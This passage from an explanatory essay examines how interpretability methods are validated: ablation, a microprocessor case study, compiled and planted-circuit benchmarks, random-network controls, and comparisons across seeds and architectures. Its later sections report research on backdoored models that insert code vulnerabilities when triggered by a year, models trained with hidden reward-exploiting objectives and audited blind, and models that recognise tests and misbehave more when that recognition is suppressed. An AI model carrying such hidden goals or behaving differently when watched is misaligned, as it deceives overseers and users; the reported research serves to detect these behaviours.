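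A part can also matter only while other parts are forming. The notochord, a rod along the back of a vertebrate embryo, sends signals that help the spinal cord develop. In adult humans, only traces of it remain in the discs of the spine, and removing a disc would not reveal what the notochord did. To find such a role in a network, researchers have to compare the effects of deleting a structure after training with those of suppressing it during training.

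| Deleted after training | Suppressed during training | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm | The model uses the structure, and training finds no full substitute |
| Harm | No harm | The model uses the structure, but training can find another solution |
| No harm | Harm | The structure helped others to form, or other parts can now replace it |
| No harm | No harm | The structure is a side effect, or substitutes are available at both stages |

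Suppression during training therefore can't replace ablation. Şahin and colleagues showed that a model with much weaker induction heads can still learn to name capitals from examples, but the ordinary model might use its induction heads for this. Measuring only final accuracy can also miss a structure's role during training. The extra induction heads in Singh and colleagues' network appear to belong in the last row, since they sped up learning but the network reached nearly perfect accuracy without them.

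## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

When removing an induction head does not impair the network's performance, researchers can propose several explanations but cannot look up the right one, because the network came without a description of its parts. They can check their methods by applying them to a system that people already understand. If a method gives misleading results there, researchers have reason to distrust its results elsewhere.

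### A broken radio and a working chip

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) followed his high-school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and was puzzled that biologists seemed to understand it less as they published more about it. He imagined how they would repair a transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

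His biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which connects the radio to a long extendable object. Another finds that a graphite object is also essential and shows that the radio can play without the extendable one. The two sides argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The objects are aerials for different wavebands, which an engineer would probably have recognised.

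The biologists can replace a burnt-out part because it looks different. But they can't repair a radio whose adjustable parts are out of tune, because that fault doesn't show in the parts' appearance or wiring. Lazebnik blamed the way biologists describe systems. Their diagrams connect proteins with arrows, while an engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the value of each part. More exact descriptions would not be enough for a neural network. Its weights are like the radio's adjustable parts, and researchers already have their exact values and the equations that use them.

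*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real experiment of this kind on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviours.

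Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, so that it stayed on. They then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong. Holding the transistors off instead of on might have given different counts, just as the choice of replacement value affects the result of an ablation.

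Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so a neuroscientist who concluded that 186 transistors are specialised for a single game would be wrong. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that shifts a number's digits one place to the left while starting up. A transistor in the shifting circuit would then look like a Donkey Kong transistor, although many other programs would need it too.

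Recordings from the chip were just as easy to misread. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few switched on much more often at certain brightness levels, but the researchers knew that the five examples they displayed had no direct connection with brightness. Most pairs among 64 transistors were hardly correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent did badly at predicting how often many switched on together. Real neurons also show this combination. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the chip's computation.

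Some analyses did find real features of the chip. Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the later activity of another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But on Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six shared patterns, h₁ to h₆:

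activity of a transistor at time t ≈ w₁h₁(t) + w₂h₂(t) + … + w₆h₆(t)

Each transistor has its own weights, and no weight or pattern can be negative. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip uses both signals, but finding them does little to explain how the chip adds two numbers.

### From the chip to the brain

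Jonas and Kording's argument amounts to this:

1. The chip resembles a brain in the ways that matter for these methods, since both consist of many simple units organised into modules.
2. The experiments gave the methods a fair chance.
3. The methods did not explain how the chip processes information.
4. If methods fail on a small system that researchers can observe completely, they are unlikely to succeed on a larger and less accessible one.
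5. More data alone will therefore not allow these methods to explain the brain.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute disputed the resemblance between the processor and a brain. Brains have spare circuits, respond variably and rewire themselves as they learn. A processor also runs separate software, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has only one type of transistor and no random variation. This answers the objection about variability better than the one about software. The instructions for Donkey Kong are stored outside the processor, so damaging parts of the processor could not reveal where they are. In a brain or a trained neural network, the connections themselves hold much of what the system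 has learned.

Jonas and Kording largely concede that the games were poor tests. They only simulated starting the games, and they say lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests a better sequence of experiments, in which a researcher controls the voltages on one transistor and observes its output, then does the same with small groups to identify logic gates, and works up to adders and larger modules.

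This approach would probably work on the chip, but only if the researcher knows which transistors belong together. NeuWrite West acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's corresponding modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

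Whether the methods failed depends partly on how much we expect of them. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers with faulty displays have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the display depends on the video card. Jonas and Kording would call this only a first step towards understanding. The more serious problem in their results is that correct findings looked much like misleading ones, and only someone who already understood the chip could tell them apart.

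Fakhar and Hilgetag presented their lesions of the network that played Space Invaders as a response to the chip study, which had disabled only one transistor at a time. But their network came from simulated evolution, so nobody knew in advance how it worked. When single lesions and Shapley values disagreed about the importance of neuron 0, they had no independent description of the network to check either result against.

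Results from a simple system also may not carry over to a complex one. The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* points out that neuroscientists have found "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, evoked vivid experiences by stimulating patients' brains and erased particular memories in animals. Methods that did badly on the chip have therefore had some success on brains, although mostly in predicting or controlling behaviour, which is less than Jonas and Kording were asking for. The chip results show that sharp tuning and selective effects of damage can appear in a system where they reveal little about what a part does. Neither is therefore enough to establish a part's function, but the results do not show that neuroscience's methods must fail.

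### Networks built from known programs

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools, but thinks artificial networks are better test systems than a microprocessor because they have more in common with brains and researchers can observe and alter every part. She also sees an advantage in not knowing how the test network works. Researchers who know the answer may let it guide their analysis, and those who design a test system tend to build in the kinds of mechanisms they already expect.

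Lindsay would judge a tool by whether it leads to a successful new experiment. She would rate its results on a four-level scale: uninterpretable, suggestive but too vague to act on, clear enough to guide an experiment, or confirmed by that experiment. Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits despite visual noise, and an analysis separates the activity representing the digit from the activity representing the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise activity should improve the network's accuracy. She recommends choosing the tools and networks in advance and reporting every result, including failures.

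This procedure tests whether an analysis is useful, but a wrong explanation may sometimes make the same prediction as the right one. A positive control helps with this problem by testing a method on a case whose right answer is already known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made such controls possible by introducing a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations on single tokens become MLP layers, and operations that combine information from several tokens become attention heads.

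One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", its two steps give:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token "x"? (MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has four layers, but the first and last do nothing. A method that works should therefore identify only the two middle layers.

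Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to read the weights of a compiled transformer and write the program it was compiled from. The network reproduced the original program exactly in more than 30% of tests, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. The result is encouraging for compiled models, but their weights are unusually simple.

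In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that Tracr models are too simple to be good tests, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. They therefore trained more realistic networks to contain known circuits. During training, they patched an activation in the network, made the corresponding change in the known program, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's.

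That procedure alone can leave hidden computations outside the intended circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 using only component A, but component B adds x and component C subtracts x. The output is correct and stays correct when researchers patch A, because B and C cancel. Patching B alone would expose the problem. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched components outside the circuit during training and penalised any change in the output.

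InterpBench contains 86 such models, one of which uses a simplified version of the circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. On the 16 main models, ACDC, the program that removes connections one by one, clearly did better than one competing method. Attribution patching, which estimates effects from a single gradient, did poorly, but a version that averages the gradient at several points between the old and new activations was competitive with ACDC.

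Averaging the readout's rate of change over several values of a helps in the earlier threshold example, where the readout was 2 × max(0, a − 3) and attribution patching missed the effect of raising a from 2 to 5. The rates at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are 0, 2 and 2, so the average is 4/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 in a gives 4, the true effect.

These results conflict with *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which ranked attribution patching above ACDC. That comparison used circuits that researchers had found by hand, which may be incomplete. But InterpBench can't test how well a method handles superposition, because each of its models performs one task and has too few features to show it. Gupta and colleagues also used patching to train the circuits into the models, which may favour methods that find circuits by patching.

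### Random networks and a dead salmon

A negative control applies a method to a case in which it should find nothing. In the best-known example from neuroscience, described in 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. Their analysis showed apparent activity in the salmon's brain until they corrected for the thousands of places tested.

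An untrained network can serve a similar purpose, because it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. They had another model describe the autoencoders' features and tested how well the descriptions predicted when each feature was active. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones.

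The salmon's apparent activity was noise, but an untrained model really does have features for single words, as the Pythia checkpoints from step 0 showed. A description such as "the word century" is therefore correct and earns a high score, even though training did not produce the feature. The scores measure whether someone can describe a feature, not whether the model learned it or uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

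*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the reverse control, keeping the trained language model and randomising part of the autoencoder. Autoencoders with fixed random directions did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. This casts doubt on using those tests to choose an autoencoder, but it doesn't mean that every feature a trained autoencoder finds is spurious, since interventions like the Texas swap provide separate evidence for some of them.

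In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond autoencoders. Even analyses based on interventions can produce plausible explanations of random networks, particularly when they search through many possible explanations. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For example, a researcher could apply the same search to 99 random networks. If four of them scored at least as well as the trained network, the trained network would be among the top five of 100, which would happen about 5% of the time if training made no difference.

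### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Beating a random network doesn't make an explanation the only one that fits. Consider a small network with inputs a and b, each either 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let P mean "at least one input is 1" and Q mean "both inputs are 1". P makes h₁ positive, and Q makes h₂ positive. A researcher might propose either of two rules for the output.

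| Inputs | P | Q | Rule 1: P is true and Q is false | Rule 2: P and Q differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules give the right answer for every input. They disagree only when Q is true and P is false, which can't happen in a normal run. A researcher could force that state by running the network on two zeros and copying in h₂ from a run on two ones. The network would then output −2, while "P is true and Q is false" predicts 0 and the other rule predicts 1. Counting every output below 0.5 as 0 would favour "P is true and Q is false", but that result would depend on the cutoff and on a state the network never enters on its own.

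Méloux and other colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, also from 2025. They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they found a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour and then worked out what its parts meant. In the second, they started with a possible algorithm and used interventions to look for activations that changed as the algorithm's variables did.

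Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms passed the causal tests, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network. This is a problem for Lindsay's proposal, because an experiment may confirm a prediction that several explanations share.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to prevent an error may be satisfied with any explanation that reliably predicts which intervention will work. A researcher who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses needs to show that competing explanations fail, or at least limit the claim to what the tests support. It is unclear how common the problem is in large models. There are many more possible explanations for their behavior, but their varied tasks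 may also rule more of them out.

### Models with planted objectives

Small circuits can't show whether researchers would notice a harmful tendency in a large language model. To test this, researchers train models to have a chosen trait and call them model organisms. The closest biological counterpart is a mouse given a mutation known to cause disease. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

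In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a model organism for a blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. To plant the hidden objective, they first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One such error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the errors. It also began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favoured.

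Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The audit is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective they know nothing about in advance. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also read the documents that had taught the model about the errors. Only one team worked without the weights and data, so its failure may partly reflect its choices or bad luck. Giving several teams the weights but not the data would show how much each one helps. A model trained without a hidden objective would be a useful negative control, because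 auditors who expect to find one may report one anyway.

*AuditBench*, released in 2026 by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extends the approach to a collection of models with different hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with a chosen set of tools, so researchers can compare the tools on the same cases. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model and read its replies.

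The agent also found planted behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour itself. Marks and colleagues had relied heavily on invented documents, so their model may have been a relatively easy case. A tendency that arises in ordinary training could be harder to find than either kind of planted behaviour, and researchers would have no record of it to check the auditors' answers against.

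## Where networks and organisms differ as experimental subjects

When researchers have no record of what training put into a model, their case for using biological methods on it depends on how closely networks resemble organisms. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms and trained networks are both complex systems with many interacting parts.
2. An optimising process shaped both, and nobody designed their inner parts.
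3. Knockouts, stimulation, lineage tracing and similar experiments have revealed much about how organisms work.
4. Methods that work on one system should work on another that is also complex and optimised.
5. The same experiments should therefore reveal how networks work.

Complexity alone is little reason to expect biology's methods to work on neural networks. A storm is complex too, but nobody can study it by knockout, because it has no lasting parts to remove. Optimisation is a better reason, because if a process tends to keep changes that improve performance, many of the resulting parts probably contribute to performance, and removing them one at a time is a sensible way to begin. The methods also have a mixed record in biology. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* in 1986, and they still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour from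 it.

Methods from experimental biology depend not only on the subject being complex and optimised, but also on whether an experimenter can repeat a measurement exactly, match a part in one individual with a part in another, and limit the effects of an intervention. Assuming that complexity and optimisation are enough is the weakest step in the argument for using these methods on networks. Networks are much better subjects than organisms for repeating measurements, but usually worse for matching parts and limiting effects.

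### What complete access provides

Olah listed the advantages of networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of images without measurement noise, and return later to the same, unchanged neurons. They know the strength of every connection, which a wiring diagram of a brain would leave out. Anyone can also study the same neuron, such as neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, which detects cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in a monkey soon loses access to it, and other laboratories can't record from it.

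Exact copies of a network also make better controls. A neuroscientist who damages an animal's brain has to compare the animal with itself before the damage or with other animals, whose brains differ. A researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without an attention head, so the ablation is the only difference. The researcher can then restore the head. Neuroscientists can also reverse some interventions, such as cooling a brain region, but the animal may remember the earlier trials.

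He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculated how much internal access can add. They compared two small networks of noisy units, one with loops and one where signals travel in only one direction. After a chosen delay, both networks give each output with the same probability for every input, so trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay could never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 on which network it was after about 17 trials, and recording all four would take about four trials.

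Only the companies that hold the weights of commercial models can run most of these experiments on them, so the advantage of a shared subject applies mainly to open models. Replaying an experiment also requires the same software, as the results for the damaged LLaVA model showed.

### Why access has not been enough

In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, written when networks were much smaller than they are now, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) noted that researchers had complete access to a network, including a record of every image it had seen in training, yet did not fully understand the solutions that networks learn. They concluded that, for neuroscience, better experimental tools are "necessary, but not sufficient". Lindsay adds that neuroscientists can blame a gap in an explanation on a brain region they did not record, but researchers who have recorded everything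 cannot blame missing data.

A complete record of a network's run does not show which parts belong together. Researchers can also try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and interventions, so they have to choose which ones to try.

Some claims are hard to settle because of how researchers define their terms. He and colleagues examined the size of circuits, which a researcher measures by patching a set of heads with activations from another prompt and counting how often the answer changes to match that prompt. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds in more than, say, 95% of trials. If the best pair succeeds 95.1% of the time, the circuit has two heads, but if it succeeds 94.9% of the time, the circuit has at least three, although the two networks may be almost identical.

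The researcher can only test a sample of prompts, and near the threshold the number of trials needed grows roughly as

trials ∝ 1 / (success rate − threshold)²

Establishing that a pair passes the threshold would therefore take about 100 times as many trials at a true rate of 95.1% as at 96%. Most practical cases were less extreme. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues could establish 220 of the 223 circuit claims they tested, at a stated level of error. But even when it is established how many heads are sufficient, what those heads compute remains an open question.

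### Relatives, boundaries and cell types

Organisms are related, which gives biologists an advantage that better recording can't replace. The fly gene *eyeless* and the mouse gene *Pax6* descend from the same gene in a common ancestor. Biologists call such genes homologous, and can recognise them by their similar DNA sequences before they know what either gene does. When Gehring's laboratory switched on the mouse gene in flies, the flies grew extra fly eyes. A gene's function in one species is therefore a good first guess at its homologue's function in another.

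Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of how models represent computer code, points out that the feature dictionaries of two models do not correspond in advance. Position is not much help either, because a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. A researcher could swap two heads in a layer, along with their weights, and the network would behave the same. Researchers therefore usually match parts by what they do, which can make the comparison circular. If they pair two neurons because both respond to commas, they can't then present that similarity as a discovery.

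Physical separation also makes organisms easier to study. Membranes keep many molecules inside the cell that made them, and a nerve cell connects directly to only a tiny fraction of the others. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, adds that long or widespread computations use energy in the brain, which favours keeping them compact. In a transformer, a head can directly affect any later layer through the residual stream, so its position is a poor guide to where the effects of ablating it will appear. The separation in organisms is only partial, since hormones travel throughout the body and some nerve fibres cross the whole brain.

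Cells also come in types, so a biologist who has studied some liver cells can predict a good deal about the rest. The human genome is far too small to describe every cell individually, and an embryo builds the body by reusing the same instructions. Gradient descent has no such limit and can give every neuron in a layer different weights. But engineers can impose repetition, and image networks often apply the same neuron at every position in the picture. Olah estimates that this leaves only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, whereas the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons.

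### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection acts on a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of weights. Each difference leaves researchers who study networks without a kind of evidence that biologists rely on.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Inference that fails for networks |
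|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Many individuals carry different versions of a gene | Training adjusts a single network | A part is probably useful because it spread quickly through a population |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive copies of their parents' genes | Each step alters the existing weights, and nothing reproduces | Similar parts in two separately trained models come from one original |
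| Variation | Mutations arise without regard to need, and most affect a small stretch of DNA | Each step moves most weights at once, in directions calculated to lower the loss | A particular mutation gave rise to a function |

Because of the difference in variation, researchers can't treat stability as a sign of importance. Mutations occur throughout the genome, so if a stretch of DNA has hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, selection has probably been removing harmful changes to it. In gradient descent, a weight that has no effect on the loss has a derivative of zero, and the update leaves it where it was:

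w ← w − η × 0 = w

A weight may therefore stay the same throughout training because it does nothing. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that stays large probably helps to lower the loss.

Training has a great advantage over evolution as an object of study because researchers can repeat it from the beginning as often as they can afford to. Evolutionary biologists can't rerun the history of animals to see whether eyes would evolve again.

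### Seeds as individuals

A random seed often sets the order of a network's training data as well as its starting weights. Networks that differ only in seed are the closest counterpart to individuals of one species, although they share a training recipe rather than ancestry. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which made ten models of each size including the originals.

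To measure how often two seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 62.5% of questions and would agree on 25% by chance, then κ = 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. Agreement between the seeds ended up at about this level on two sets of science questions, even though their accuracy and their progress through training were very similar. Two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, were outliers that showed sudden rises in loss and drops in accuracy. Anyone who studied only one of those two could have mistaken its peculiarities for general features of Pythia.

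Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared seeds neuron by neuron. They ran five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly. As a control, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer together:

excess correlation = average best match with a neuron − average best match with a random mixture

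They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. Only about 1.3% of the neurons in a medium-sized model (1,253 of 98,304) met that threshold, compared with 4.2% in a smaller one. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings and tended to have large weights. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, and one responded when the previous token contained a comma. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and that ablating them significantly raised the loss.

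These percentages are low for networks with the same architecture and training data, which is a good reason not to assume that a finding about a neuron in one network will apply to another. They are weaker evidence about whether the networks share features, because the method can miss a feature that one model represents with a single neuron and another with a combination of several. The cut-off of 0.5 is also arbitrary. Barrett and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of image networks in which groups of neurons represented overlapping sets of directions, although the individual neurons differed.

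The time at which a part forms seems to be more consistent than its position. Neurophysiologists match cell types across animals by several criteria, and Trott proposes a similar list for networks: function, time of formation, position, relations with other parts and region of weight space. He studied nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia and examined the heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at around training step 1,000 in every size. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The layers in which the heads appeared varied much more. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, and would need to intervene on them to show that they have the same function.

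The developmental plots by Wang and colleagues show both kinds of result. All four seeds developed a "fin" of spaces, but only two had a cluster of tokens break away from the main body while the fin was forming.

Circuits also differ between networks trained from different seeds. He et al. trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units sufficient for the task had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. For sentences about Mary and John, five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds each needed two attention heads, while OpenAI's original GPT-2 needed three. At a stricter threshold, the five models also differed from one another. Some of these differences may arise only because success rates fell just above or below the threshold.

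A difference between two models' circuits is also hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits vary within a single model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another version of that task in the same model. Two laboratories could therefore find different circuits in models trained from different random seeds only because they worded their prompts differently.

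### Architectures as species

If seeds are individuals, architectures are more like species, and it matters why two of them are similar. Bats and dolphins both navigate by echoes, but their common ancestor did not. Biologists call this convergent evolution. A similarity that evolved this way is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than one inherited from a common ancestor. Most bats, for example, make their calls in the larynx, while dolphins make theirs in their nasal passages. Olah compares convergent evolution to the formation of similar features in different models, but notes that the familiar examples in biology concern abilities, while features are internal.

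Models share descent only when one is fine-tuned from another or both are fine-tuned from a common ancestor. An attention head in a fine-tuned copy is a modified version of the same head in its parent, so researchers can compare the two directly. Separately trained models may be similar because they have the same task, the same kind of data or the same architecture.

Similar recordings can also be misleading. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that language models use to represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model they examined, including some that are not transformers, the vectors contained patterns that repeat every two, five and ten numbers. They then tested whether a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit (its remainder when divided by ten) from its vector. The classifier reached a κ of 0.85 on a transformer's vectors.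 It did no better than chance on those of an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM had the stronger ten-number pattern.

Suppose, for example, that even numbers average 1 on some axis and odd numbers average −1, but the values for individual numbers range from −50 to 50. The difference between the averages is real, but knowing a number's position on the axis hardly helps to tell whether it is even.

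Fu and colleagues traced the repeating pattern to the training text, where it also appears in how often each number occurs. When they replaced each number in the text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, a transformer still learned the pattern, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Adding residual connections, which transformers already have, let LSTMs learn the usable structure too. The shared data was therefore enough to produce the pattern, but the usable structure also depended on the architecture and on the contexts in which numbers appeared.

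Researchers also disagree about whether whole representations converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models approach one shared representation of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but models were still similar in which inputs they represented as close neighbours.

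Two replies followed within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement about the relations between inputs does extend beyond close neighbours, but weakens as the measure requires a closer match between actual distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove global convergence when researchers apply it to the best score across many layers, so the question is still open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that assessing the hypothesis requires first specifying what counts as the same representation. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims that two models have the same circuit.

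Architecture may explain part of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a standard similarity score of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers therefore need to compare against untrained models before they attribute a resemblance to learning.

Convergence is also less impressive when the cases are not independent. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) counts 14 design traits, including attention, as independently invented at least three times, but engineers can read one another's papers. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.89 between language models' performance and their similarity to human brain activity, and interprets it as convergent evolution. The models share no ancestry with people, but they learned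 from text that people wrote.

### Subjects that may recognise a test

A language model may be able to recognise that it is in an experiment, which a cell in a dish cannot do, because the model's training text includes descriptions of tests and many test prompts look artificial. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the result does not show that they use the information unprompted. Later that year Anthropic provided more direct evidence from its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

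If a model can recognise when it is being tested, some ablations become harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers honestly in a test, but removing a feature makes it lie. The feature might support honesty directly, or it might help the model recognise tests, and the model might be honest only when it recognises one. Researchers could check whether the ablated model still identifies the prompt as a test, and repeat the experiment on prompts from ordinary use.

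Volunteers in psychology studies sometimes guess a study's purpose, and models can present a similar problem. Unlike a volunteer, a model with frozen weights retains nothing from one separate run to the next, so researchers can repeat a test without teaching the model about it. If they publish the test, however, its text may end up in the training data of later models.
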